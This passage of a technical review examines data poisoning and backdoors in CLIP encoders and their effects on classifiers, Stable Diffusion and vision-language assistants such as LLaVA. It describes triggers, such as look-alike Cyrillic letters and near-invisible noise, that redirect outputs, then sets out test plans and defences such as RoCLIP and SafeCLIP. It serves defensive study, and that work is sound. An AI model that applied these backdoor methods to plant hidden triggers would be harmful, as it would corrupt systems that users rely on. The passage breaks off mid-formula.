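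The reranking test left little room for the trigger to raise the score. For the basic version, Hit@1 was already 0.985 without the trigger, so it could rise by at most 0.015. The search of COCO images is a fairer test because queries about cars should rarely return aircraft, which leaves the score room to rise. In that test, the trigger left Hit@1 unchanged and raised Hit@5 by 0.005, or one query in 200. The researchers ran the COCO test only on the basic version.

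Even the best variant put its target in the top five results in only about a fifth of cases in its own test, so the audit mostly shows that a weak attack doesn't carry over to other tasks. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also reports that combining poisoned captions with an image backdoor produces more retrieval hits than the image backdoor alone. The audit does not cover this combination.

Xiang and colleagues also built their own attack that works through the text encoder, but it changes the model's weights directly, so it doesn't show what poisoned web data can do.

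### How far the audit's results reach

The success of the image-trigger attacks in classification varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 or less over three seeds. The audit's narrow range of tests is a more serious limit, since nearly all the classification results come from ten classes of very small pictures and one architecture. Xiang and colleagues call their selection representative rather than exhaustive. With 1,000 classes, a triggered image would be compared with far more competing texts, and a larger encoder might store the backdoor differently.

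The audit also measures attack success, which is distinct from cluster structure. A success rate of 0.9998 means that nearly every triggered image lies nearest to the target's text, but it doesn't measure whether the clean photographs of two classes have moved closer together. Chen and Zhu likewise argue that examiners should check the geometry as well as attack success.

In one of the audit's tests, poisoning may have changed the models' choices even without a trigger. The researchers gave each model 1,005 fixed groups of ten images, each group with two images of the target, and had it pick the best match for a query. The clean CLIP picked a target image in 38.4% of groups, while the four models whose attacks have no text trigger did so in 23.1% to 35.3%. The researchers compared these models only with the original CLIP, not with a benign control, so either the poison or the fine-tuning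 that came with it could have caused the difference.

An attack marked "not applicable" may still do harm. If the attacker's target is "aeroplane" and a hospital uses the encoder to sort X-rays, no image can receive that label. But the triggered images may still form a tight cluster, and a classifier would then tend to give them all the same label, whatever they show.

### Poisoned data for the classifier itself

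A classifier can also fail when its encoder is sound, if someone has poisoned the labelled images used to train the classifier. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* examines this case, using trustworthy, frozen encoders and poisoning only the training data for the linear classifier on top.

One experiment used the image encoder of an OpenAI CLIP model. With clean data, the classifier reached 92.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers then added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 2.9%.

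| Poisoned images | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No limit on their appearance | 41.20 |
| Kept similar to normal images | 4.39 |
| A stronger method, after removal of abnormal images | 7.05 |

The largest drop depends on images that are obviously not photographs. In a parallel experiment with an encoder trained on images alone, the poisoned images had pixel values about 290 times larger than normal, which a simple check would catch. When the attacker has to keep pixel values within a normal range, the damage is moderate. Under the same limits, the damage was larger on medical images, which differ more from the encoder's training data. Adding 150 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones lowered scores by 11 to 15 points.

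Freezing the encoder also limits the damage from an attacker who can alter every training image, because the poison can then affect only the classifier's linear boundaries. Under such an attack, a classifier on a frozen encoder lost 7.88 points. When all the weights were trained, a network that started from the same pretrained weights lost 29.04 points, and one that started from random weights lost 75.53.

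In every test with a frozen encoder, each photograph has the same embedding before and after the poisoning. Its drift is zero, and the silhouette scores of clean images don't change, so examining the encoder can't reveal this kind of attack. To tell whether the labelled data or the encoder is at fault, the examiner can train a new classifier on the same encoder with trusted labels. If accuracy recovers, the fault was in the labelled data. If accuracy on one concept stays low but is high with the clean reference, the encoder is the likelier cause.

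### A test plan

The examiner runs three tests on the suspect encoder, the clean reference and the benign controls, giving them all the same inputs. Each test covers the suspected target, its neighbourhood and the matched unrelated concepts from the drift measurements.

| Test | Set-up | What to record for each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot labels | The same class names and prompts for every encoder | Accuracy, and which wrong labels appear |
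| Linear probe | Trusted labels; once with many per concept and once with about five | Accuracy at both sizes |
| Search in both directions | One fixed collection of images and captions | Hit@K for the right match, and the best rank of a match from the suspected other concept |

The wrong labels a model assigns matter as much as its accuracy. If accuracy on sheep photographs falls by ten points and nearly all the errors are "aeroplane", poisoning is a better explanation than general degradation from fine-tuning. For the same reason, the search test records the rank of aeroplane photographs as well as that of the right photograph. Yang and colleagues needed both ranks because their poisoned model found the right photographs almost as well as the clean one.

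The number of prompts and the size of the text encoder can both change a clean model's scores. *Recursive CLIP* (2026) combines the usual 80 prompt templates for zero-shot classification on ImageNet, and reports slightly lower scores with only one. According to *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), average accuracy over 30 zero-shot tasks falls once the text encoder exceeds a certain size. Comparing an unpoisoned model with a clean reference whose text encoder is a different size could therefore make the unpoisoned model look damaged.

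In a small test set, a few items can noticeably change the percentage. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* treats a rise from 39.26% to 41.48% on one benchmark, a difference of three pairs of test items, as ordinary variation between seeds. It helps to count the individual images whose results changed. Suppose the clean reference model labels 180 of 200 sheep photographs correctly and the suspect model labels 160 correctly, losing 24 that the reference got right and gaining 4 that it got wrong. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0002.

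That probability shows only that the two encoders differ. To find out how much of the drop in accuracy goes beyond what ordinary training would cause, the examiner can apply the same correction as for drift, using accuracy instead of the drift score.

The pattern across the three tests suggests where to look next:

| Zero-shot labels | Linear probe | Search | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Worse | Positions of texts relative to images; swap the encoders |
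| Worse | Worse | Worse | Overlap between image clusters |
| Unchanged | Worse with few labels only | Unchanged | Image clusters that have moved closer but remain separable |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Single images that lie close to many texts |

If the examiner knows or suspects a trigger, they need to run each test again with the trigger added to the pictures. This second run should include the clean reference model as well as the suspect model, because the trigger might make the pictures harder to recognise even without poisoning.

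## Testing the effect on image generators and vision-language models

A classifier or search engine compares embeddings directly, while an image generator or a vision-language model (an assistant that answers questions about pictures) passes them to a second network trained to interpret them. The generator and the vision-language model usually each use only one half of the contrastive encoder, so the same poisoned encoder can ruin one and leave the other unaffected.

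### How a generator uses text embeddings

Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of the tests below, uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder. The text encoder turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A second network, the U-Net, starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. At each step it uses the prompt's vectors through cross-attention, which links regions of the picture to words. An image decoder then turns the result into pixels.

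*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) examines the stage at which a prompt gets its meaning. Braunstein and colleagues took 1,000 nouns that people had rated on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous, and trained linear regressions to predict the ratings from Stable Diffusion's internal values. The predictions fitted human ratings best at the last layers of the text encoder. During generation, the attributes became harder to tell apart. They conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the rest of the system works as a visual decoder. If so, the U-Net is unlikely to correct a prompt whose embedding has moved to the wrong place. However, the prompts were single nouns, so the conclusion may not extend to styles or relations between objects.

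The harm also depends on when the poisoned encoder enters the system. Suppose training has only rotated a text encoder's whole space by 90 degrees, leaving the clusters intact. A generator trained with the original encoder would produce the wrong images for its prompts if it were given the rotated one, while a generator trained with the rotated encoder would work normally. Drift measured before fitting a rotation is therefore more relevant when someone swaps the encoder into a finished generator, and drift measured after fitting is more relevant when the developers trained the generator with the suspect encoder.

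### How a vision-language model uses image features

A typical vision-language model uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, because a large language model processes the words. The image encoder produces features for small patches of the picture. A projection layer maps these features into the language model's input space, alongside the words of the question.

These features differ from the embeddings that a zero-shot classifier uses. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that a vision-language model uses the encoder's hidden states, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers for one picture, whereas a final CLIP embedding may have 512. An examiner who measures only the final embedding could miss damage in the features that the vision-language model receives, or in the sequence of token vectors that an image generator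 uses.

| What the poisoning changed | Generator with CLIP's text encoder | Assistant with CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | Can draw the wrong thing | Unaffected |
| Image encoder only | Unaffected | Can misread pictures |
| Only the network that receives the embeddings | Can draw the wrong thing, with no drift in the encoder | Can misread pictures, with no drift in the encoder |

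Xiang and colleagues swapped encoders and found that three image-trigger backdoors were almost entirely in the image encoder. These backdoors should have little or no effect on a generator like Stable Diffusion, even if they reliably fool a classifier.

### Whether developers freeze the encoder

Many developers keep the encoder's weights fixed while they train the rest of the system. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes this as the typical way to use CLIP in vision-language models, search systems and safety-critical applications. According to Liu and Zhang, developers do this because training an encoder is expensive and further changes could make it worse. LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used families of open vision-language models, both use frozen encoders.

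These descriptions of practice are general, so the examiner has to check which encoder a given system uses and whether its makers retrained it. The experiments below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, all released in 2022 or 2023. The results may not carry over to newer systems, which may combine several encoders or train them further.

Freezing preserves whatever the poisoning did. Retraining could weaken the damage, but the examiner then needs a benign control retrained in the same way.

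### A backdoored text encoder without its trigger

Chen and Zhu give the most detailed study of damage to a generator's text encoder. Their main test case is an attack developed for Stable Diffusion in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022). The attack changes the text encoder's weights and leaves the U-Net and image decoder unchanged. The altered encoder maps a prompt containing the trigger to the embedding of a different prompt, or of the same prompt with an added attribute such as a style. In one example, replacing a Latin "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley instead of boats on a lake.

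The attacker fine-tunes the encoder and publishes the altered version. No poisoned pairs enter anyone else's training, so this isn't strictly data poisoning. The attack can show how a damaged text encoder affects a generator, but not how much damage a given number of poisoned pairs would cause.

Struppek and colleagues trained the encoder to keep the embeddings of clean prompts close to their original positions. To check this, they compared the clean and poisoned encoders' embeddings of 10,000 captions. Zero-shot accuracy on a version of ImageNet was 69.82% for the clean model and only slightly lower even for encoders with many backdoors. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. The clean generator had an FID of 17.05, and FID improved with more backdoors that replace whole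 prompts.

None of these checks is sensitive to damage around a single concept. FID doesn't compare pictures with their prompts, so a generator could score well by drawing excellent pictures of the wrong things. ImageNet's classes are objects and animals, so losing a photographic style would hardly affect accuracy on them. Chen and Zhu argue that such averages hid damage close to the backdoor's target, and they tested prompts from that neighbourhood.

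#### The prompts and the drift

The trigger in these tests was the character "6", and none of the target-related or control prompts contained it. Each set of prompts combined 20 subjects with six descriptions.

| Set | Subjects | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 20 common ones, such as "a cat" and "a bridge" | "grayscale photo", "monochrome photo" and similar |
| Blur | The same 20 | "motion blur photo", "defocused photo" and similar |
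| Dog | 20 dogs, such as "a puppy" and "a husky" | "photo", "portrait photo" and similar |
| Neutral | The same 20 common ones | "photo", "portrait photo" and similar |

Chen and Zhu divided the mean drift of the target-related prompts by that of control prompts in the same poisoned encoder. The ratio was 9.43 for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.17 for blur and 1.50 for dog. For the style backdoors, some target-related prompts drifted much further than the rest.

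A high ratio doesn't mean the drift was large. Mean drifts of 0.0943 and 0.01 have a ratio of 9.43, and so do 0.00943 and 0.001. The control drift should be small here because the attack trains the encoder not to change how it encodes clean prompts. The damage to the pictures is therefore a better guide to the size of the problem.

The black-and-white set also mixes the backdoor's target phrase, "black-and-white photo", with near-synonyms such as "grayscale photo". Chen and Zhu's theory predicts that the target moves little and that neighbours such as these move more, but a single average over the set can't test this.

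The neutral set includes "a dog" among its subjects, so if it served as the control for the dog backdoor, six of its 120 prompts also belong to the dog set. Removing them would raise the ratio only from 1.50 to about 1.54.

#### The pictures

Chen and Zhu generated two pictures from each prompt with the same random seed, one using the clean encoder and one using the poisoned encoder. They used a separate, clean CLIP model to measure how well each picture matched its prompt. A separate model is essential because a poisoned encoder might rate its own mistakes as correct. The score for each prompt is the similarity for the poisoned encoder's picture minus the similarity for the clean encoder's picture, so a negative score means that the poisoned encoder produced a worse match.

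With the black-and-white backdoor, some prompts for black-and-white pictures produced colour ones. Similarity fell by up to about 0.10, a third of the typical value of 0.30, while the scores of control prompts stayed near zero. Welch's t-test comparing the groups gave $t = -3.61$ and $p < 0.001$.

The average fall in similarity must have been much smaller than 0.10. If each of the 120 prompts per group counts as one observation, a $t$ of −3.61 means the groups differed by 0.47 standard deviations. For the average fall to be 0.10, the standard deviation would have to be more than 0.2, which is implausible for similarities of around 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the average fall would be about 0.014.

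The p-value also overstates the evidence, because the 120 prompts share 20 subjects. Counting only one value per subject would change $t$ to −1.47 and raise the p-value to about 0.15. The correct p-value is probably between the two. Chen and Zhu report that the shift was consistent across random seeds, but not whether the seeds were for training or for generating pictures.

The benign control, a clean encoder fine-tuned on ordinary image-caption pairs, was tested only on general prompts. Testing it on the black-and-white prompts too would have been more informative. Counting the pictures that contained colour would also have helped, since CLIP similarity is only an indirect measure of whether a picture is black and white.

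Chen and Zhu contrast their result with a smaller drop, from about 0.30 to 0.28, which they attribute to Struppek and colleagues. Those figures seem to measure how well the attack works rather than its effect on clean prompts. *Rickrolling the Artist* compares the score for triggered pictures with a baseline of 0.30, which is the similarity between the attacker's target prompts and pictures that the clean generator made from them.

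#### The dog backdoor

For the dog backdoor, the same test found no difference between dog prompts and unrelated ones ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$). The positive sign means that the dog pictures did very slightly better than the unrelated ones. Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that the backdoor caused severe failures for a few dog prompts, and they give the lower quantiles of the change in similarity:

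| Quantile | Dog prompts | Unrelated prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 | −0.0059 |
| 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 | −0.0032 |
| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 | +0.0008 |

These figures don't support the claim of severe failures. The difference shrinks and then reverses towards the extreme end, whereas it should grow if a few dog prompts had failed badly. With 120 prompts and one score for each, the 5% quantile depends on about six prompts and the 1% quantile on one or two.

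Chen and Zhu suggest that styles are more fragile than objects, because a style is a direction that many prompts share. They base this on the contrast between the black-and-white and dog backdoors. The idea is plausible, but they tested only two styles and one object.

#### Sensitivity and collapse

Chen and Zhu also found higher local sensitivity and directional concentration around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. The black-and-white set contains both "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo", which are probably so close together in the clean encoder that noise alone could produce a high local sensitivity. The neutral descriptions, such as "close-up photo" and "studio photo", differ more in meaning. Random endings such as "cinematic lighting", which could be added to prompts in either set, would reduce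 this bias. Repeating the measurements on the cleanly fine-tuned encoder would show how much of the bias remains.

The evidence that style clusters merged is a two-dimensional plot in which groups that were separate under the clean encoder overlap under the poisoned one. The study does not report silhouette scores or neighbour purity on the full embeddings, either of which could confirm the merging. The black-and-white prompts clearly drifted more than the controls, but how much the style clusters overlap is still uncertain.

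#### The other attacks

Chen and Zhu repeated some of their tests with Nightshade, the attack that makes a generator draw the wrong thing for a named concept. They trained a generator on 100 mismatched pairs built from photographs of pets. Prompts about dogs, the poisoned concept, changed most, followed by prompts about cats, and unrelated prompts changed least. They report these results as plots, without drift ratios or significance tests.

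They don't state whether this training changed the text encoder. If they had trained only the U-Net, every prompt would have had the same embedding in both generators, and the drift would have been zero. They plot a nonzero drift, so they presumably trained the text encoder too, unless they measured something other than its output. A poisoned U-Net could produce the worse pictures from unchanged embeddings, so the pictures don't show whether the text encoder changed. Either way, the training used the generator's objective rather than the contrastive loss, so the result doesn't show what 100 mismatched pairs would do to CLIP.

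The only contrastive encoder they poisoned through its training data was a small image-only ResNet trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The attack, Noisy Alignment, targeted lorikeets. Pictures of other birds moved slightly more in the embedding space than pictures of lorikeets, and both moved more than unrelated pictures. This fits the theory that a target's neighbours can move more than the target itself.

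However, the contrast with the unrelated pictures may be exaggerated if Chen and Zhu measured drift on the same pictures they used to fit a rotation. They also don't report how far the birds' embeddings move between two clean training runs. After poisoning, a projection of these embeddings looks like a narrow line, which Chen and Zhu call dimensional collapse, but they don't report the effective rank.

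Another attack, based on Textual Inversion, changed only the embedding of one placeholder token and left the rest of the text encoder frozen. Prompts without the trigger kept nearly the same similarity to their pictures, apart from rare outliers. The attack can't have changed the embeddings of prompts that don't contain the token, so any difference between their pictures made with the same seed must come from something else, such as small variations in the computation. This test therefore gives a rough idea of the noise in the picture scores.

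### Poisoned CLIP data and generated drawings

*ToxicTextCLIP* includes a small test of an image generator that uses encoders trained on poisoned pairs. The generator, CLIPDraw, adjusts a drawing to increase its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The prompt was for a cat, and the attacker's target was "boat". The table gives the drawing's similarity to "boat" (apparently the cosine times 100) and the probability of "boat" when the only alternative is "cat".

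| Encoder | Trigger in the prompt | Similarity to "boat" | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 24.03 | 19.84% |
| Trained with poisoned captions for one image | No | 23.52 | 15.98% |
| Clean | Yes | 22.79 | 13.59% |
| Backdoored | Yes | 28.26 | 100% |

Poisoning one image's captions didn't move the drawing towards a boat; its similarity to "boat" fell by 0.51, or about 0.005 in cosine similarity. The paper's general statement that the poisoned model's drawings were more similar to the target holds only for the backdoor, which was tested with the trigger sentence in the prompt. The paper does not report how the backdoored encoder responds to a prompt without the trigger, which would have been the counterpart to Chen and Zhu's test.

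*ToxicTextCLIP* attributes the lack of effect to the attack being narrow, since it changes what the encoder learns about only one image. This agrees with the earlier finding that moving one photograph hardly changes its cluster. The test is too small to rule out weaker effects, since the paper reports neither the number of drawings nor their variation. It also doesn't specify which CLIP model measured the similarities.

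According to the paper, poisoning that shifts one class towards another should have a larger effect. Yang and colleagues' experiment with sheep and aeroplanes gives some support for this, because the attack worked even when only the text encoder could change. But a sheep caption can move closer to photographs of aeroplanes without moving closer to captions about aeroplanes. Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images from text embeddings, so it might still produce a sheep, or something that is neither a sheep nor an aeroplane. Testing this would require putting the poisoned text encoder into a generator and prompting it for sheep.

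### Backdoored image encoders in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, a backdoor in the image encoder can make the assistant describe a different picture from the one it was given. Liu and Zhang tested this with an attack called BadVision. When an image contains a trigger, which is nearly invisible noise, the backdoored encoder gives it features close to those of a picture the attacker chose. In one example, a clean LLaVA model described a purple bus at a bus stop, but with the backdoored encoder and the trigger, it described a museum painting of the Mona Lisa.

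As in *Rickrolling the Artist*, the attacker fine-tunes an already trained encoder with a special objective and publishes it, rather than poisoning a training set that someone else uses. Liu and Zhang did this with LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and with MiniGPT-4's encoder, EVA, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

For COCO photographs, the trigger raised the average similarity to the target picture from 0.286 to 0.850 in CLIP and from 0.506 to 0.759 in EVA. The assistants then named the target's main content in 100% and 99% of captions.

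Average similarity doesn't reliably predict what the assistant will write, since it doesn't measure which details of the target the features contain. Noise alone, with an unmodified CLIP encoder, reached a similarity of 0.548 and fooled LLaVA in 21% of captions. An adapted version of BadEncoder, a backdoor that Xiang and colleagues also tested, reached 0.588 but succeeded in only 2%.

#### Clean and triggered pictures

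The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* gives LLaVA's scores on ordinary tests. The captioning scores measure how closely its captions agree with human ones, and the last row measures how well it can tell whether a named object is present. Higher is better in all rows.

| Test | Clean encoder | BadVision, clean pictures | BadVision, triggered pictures | BadEncoder, clean pictures |
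|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Flickr captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 38.4 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Object presence (adversarial version) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

LLaVA still answered about 35% of the questions correctly when the pictures contained the trigger, but mostly by guessing. More than a third of the questions were yes-or-no, and it got 54% of those right, compared with 14.73% of the open-ended ones. Testing mainly with yes-or-no questions could therefore badly underestimate the damage.

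On clean pictures, BadVision had almost no effect on question answering but lowered captioning scores by about 4.4 points on average. This could be a small but real loss, though ordinary fine-tuning might have caused it, since there was no benign control. The scores are also averages over whole test sets, which could hide worse performance on pictures that resemble the attacker's target, such as pictures of cats.

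Poisoning LLaVA's image encoder with BadEncoder nearly destroyed the model's captions, even for images without a trigger. On COCO photographs, the average cosine between clean and poisoned features was 0.550, a drift of 0.450, compared with a drift of 0.048 for BadVision. Liu and Zhang attribute the collapse to the loss of the encoder's normal function. If they replaced the encoder without retraining the projection layer, some of the collapse could also come from features that were still informative but had moved to positions the layer wasn't trained on. Training a new projection layer on the BadEncoder features would distinguish the two explanations.

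The harm caused by a given amount of drift varies between encoders. BadVision's drift on clean COCO photographs was 0.048 in CLIP and 0.119 in EVA, but COCO captioning scores fell by about 5% in both assistants. BadEncoder was also much less harmful to MiniGPT-4, whose score on clean photographs fell from 74.0 to 69.0.

A separate version of BadVision aims to make the assistant fail without directing it to a particular picture. It reduced LLaVA's captioning score on triggered COCO pictures from 91.2 to 2.4. This version spreads the features of triggered pictures apart, so they need not form the tight cluster typical of other backdoors. An examiner who has the trigger should therefore measure how far a picture's features move when the trigger is added, as well as how close the features of triggered pictures are to one another.

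#### After clean fine-tuning

The BadVision backdoor survived fine-tuning of the CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 93.8% and 94.7% on three datasets, and the average similarity to the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Liu and Zhang tested only this fine-tuning set-up and didn't report how it changed the assistant's performance on clean images. More data or stronger training might remove more of the backdoor.

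The backdoor also passes to every assistant that uses the same encoder. Moving it from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version needed no further training, and it succeeded every time in both. However, websites often compress or resize pictures, and according to the supplement, these changes may destroy the trigger.

#### Encoders backdoored through training data

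The BadVision results don't show that poisoned web data would have the same effect on an assistant. Liu and Zhang also tested two data-poisoning attacks, Carlini and Terzis's method and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, on two smaller CLIP encoders. They measured how much closer the embeddings of triggered pictures came to the embedding of one chosen target picture.

| Encoder (COCO pictures) | Clean | Carlini and Terzis's method | BadCLIP |
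|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.244 |

The increases are tiny, but the test is demanding because a data-poisoning attack links the trigger to captions about a class, not to the details of one picture. Triggered pictures could move a long way towards "aeroplane" in general without resembling the chosen photograph. The table therefore suggests that these attacks can't specify a false scene in detail. It doesn't rule out an assistant calling a triggered picture of a dog an aeroplane, because Liu and Zhang didn't build an assistant on these encoders.

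### Poisoning the assistant's own training data

An attacker can also leave the encoder alone and poison the examples that teach the assistant to describe pictures, as Shadowcast does. According to Liu and Zhang, this attack changes the projection layer and the language model. A picture of a dog still has the same image features, but the assistant has learned to describe it as a cat.

In Liu and Zhang's comparison, Shadowcast succeeded in 86% of tests on the smaller LLaVA model when both the poisoned examples and the test pictures showed golden retrievers, but in only 3.4% when the poisoned examples came from randomly chosen pictures. Liu and Zhang adapted the attack to their own target caption, so it may perform differently elsewhere. The results still suggest that Shadowcast works on a concept whose pictures already have similar features, much as class-to-class poisoning works on a cluster.

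*CBV* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset that others use to train vision-language models. The attacker knows nothing about the model and has no control over its training, so the attack is much closer to ordinary data poisoning than publishing an altered encoder is. The poisoned pictures look natural, and the model should behave normally until a trigger appears in its input.

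If the developers froze the encoder, examining it can't reveal these attacks, just as it can't reveal poisoned labels in a classifier's training data. To locate the fault, the examiner can put the clean reference encoder into the suspect assistant. If the assistant still calls dogs cats, the fault is in the projection layer or the language model. If the error disappears, the image encoder is the more likely cause. The clean encoder must give images nearly the same coordinates as the encoder it replaces, or the assistant may fail on every picture.

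### Running the tests

To test an image generator, the examiner generates images from each prompt used in the drift measurements, using the same set of seeds for the suspect text encoder, the clean reference and the benign controls. The test needs several seeds per prompt because even a harmless change in an embedding can alter an image's composition and raise or lower its score.

The examiner corrects for ordinary training in the same way as for drift, but uses the fall in similarity. The examiner should also count specific errors, such as colour in pictures that should be black and white, or aeroplanes where the prompt asked for sheep. People can do this for a few hundred pictures, and their judgement doesn't depend on another CLIP model.

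For a vision-language model, open-ended questions and captions are more informative than yes-or-no questions. The examiner shows each model the same trusted photographs and records which wrong objects it names. If descriptions of sheep increasingly mention aeroplanes, the examiner should inspect the image clusters of those two concepts. If the descriptions are wrong for every kind of picture, as with BadEncoder in LLaVA, the examiner should retrain the projection layer on the suspect encoder before concluding that the encoder's features no longer carry information about the images.

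## Finding poisoned pairs and checking a repair

If tests suggest that someone has poisoned an encoder, its owner can remove the suspicious pairs and train again, or try to repair the trained encoder. Other defences limit what the encoder can learn from suspicious pairs during the initial training. All of these defences work only if poisoned and clean pairs differ in the embedding space.

### Defences during training

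#### Replacing captions

Yang and colleagues based the RoCLIP training method on their observation that poisoned pairs lag behind clean ones early in training. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions. In some passes through the data, it trains each image on the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. A clean dog photograph usually gets another caption about dogs. So does a dog photograph poisoned with a lorry caption, because its embedding hasn't yet moved to the lorries. The remaining passes use the original pairs, since matching is unreliable while the encoder is still learning.

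In the 2023 tests, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of attacks on single photographs from 93.75% to 12.5%, and the success rate of backdoor attacks to as little as 0%. It could keep the rate for single photographs at 12.5% even at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only by replacing captions more often, which made the encoder worse at some tasks.

#### Leaving suspicious pairs out

SafeCLIP, from the same researchers' 2024 paper, uses the similarity between each image and its caption:

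1. For five passes through the data, it trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Dog photographs gather with other dog photographs, whatever their captions.
2. It then applies the usual contrastive loss for one pass, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links the large groups of images and captions without teaching the encoder individual pairs.
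3. It fits two overlapping bell curves, a two-component Gaussian mixture, to the cosines of all pairs. A pair enters the trusted set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9.
4. Training continues with the contrastive loss on the trusted set only. The other images and captions still train their own encoders separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the trusted set by 1% of the data.

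Yang and colleagues tested this on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 500 (0.05%) were poisoned. The first trusted set held 11.4% of the data, or about 114,000 pairs. Its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, which is less than one poisoned pair on average.

With the single pass in step 2, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the trusted set. With no pass, the figure was 12.28%, because the encoder couldn't yet compare images with captions. With two passes, it was 6.8%, because the encoder had begun to learn the poisoned pairs.

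Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 15 of 16 chosen photographs. With SafeCLIP none did, although with only 16 photographs the true success rate could still be about 20%. Accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed, and training took about 30% longer. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, SafeCLIP's warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

#### Comparing parts of images with words

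A single embedding of a whole image or caption can hide mismatched details. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the features of image patches with those of individual words. Like RoCLIP, its method, OTCCLIP, replaces captions with others from a pool, but it chooses each replacement by optimal transport, which assigns all the patches to all the words in the way that minimizes the total dissimilarity, measured as one minus the similarity.

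Suppose a photograph has one patch showing a dog and one showing sand, and each patch and word carries half the weight (the costs are invented):

| | "dog" | "beach" | "lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog patch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| sand patch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For a caption with the words "dog" and "beach", the best assignment has an average distance of half of 0.2 plus half of 0.3, or 0.25. For "lorry" and "beach", the average is 0.60. The sand matches "beach" equally well in both captions, but the image has no lorry, which raises the second average. OTCCLIP solves a slightly smoothed version of this problem for 10,000 captions in the pool, which adds computation to training. Two additional losses then align the patches and words of the new pairs.

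*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) also works with patches, but adds outside knowledge from a language model, which lists visible features that each caption implies, such as paws or thick fur. Training then penalises the encoder for attending to patches that match none of these features, and gives less weight to pairs whose images match them poorly overall. The method is also meant for class-to-class poisoning, which involves no trigger.

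### How RoCLIP and SafeCLIP fare in later comparisons

The OTCCLIP paper and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues), both from 2025, retested the two older methods. The second paper's own method removes suspicious pairs and trains again. The table gives attack success in percent on all or part of Conceptual Captions.

| Comparison and attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Newer method |
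|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTCCLIP paper, single photographs | 93.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| OTCCLIP paper, faint picture over the whole image | 99.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, patch | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, faint picture over the whole image | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, one photograph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both older methods do worse here than in their original papers, and the newer method performs best in each comparison in the paper that introduced it. The size of the difference is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 0.05% for all datasets in one sentence and 0.5% or more a few lines later. Their accuracy figures for SafeCLIP on three datasets also exactly match those in the SafeCLIP paper, so they may have copied some results instead of retraining the model.

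In the other comparison, the last row is based on a single photograph, so 100% means one successful attack. The result for the faint picture is harder to dismiss. SafeCLIP's developers reported an attack success rate of 0.3% for this kind of trigger on the same dataset, with 0.15% of the data poisoned. Huang and colleagues measured 53.6% with only 0.1% poisoned, so more poison can't explain the difference. The attack success rate published for a defence may therefore not hold for another training set-up.

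### Finding backdoor images by the density around them

To find poisoned images, Huang and colleagues train an ordinary CLIP model on the suspicious data, embed every pair, and compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Backdoor images stand out because they have few close neighbours in the batch.

A backdoor image can be far from its nearest neighbours in a batch even though, as noted earlier, backdoor images form a tight cluster. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so the rest of the cluster is usually missing and the nearest neighbours are clean images.

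The score is the simplified local outlier factor. Write $d_k(q)$ for the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

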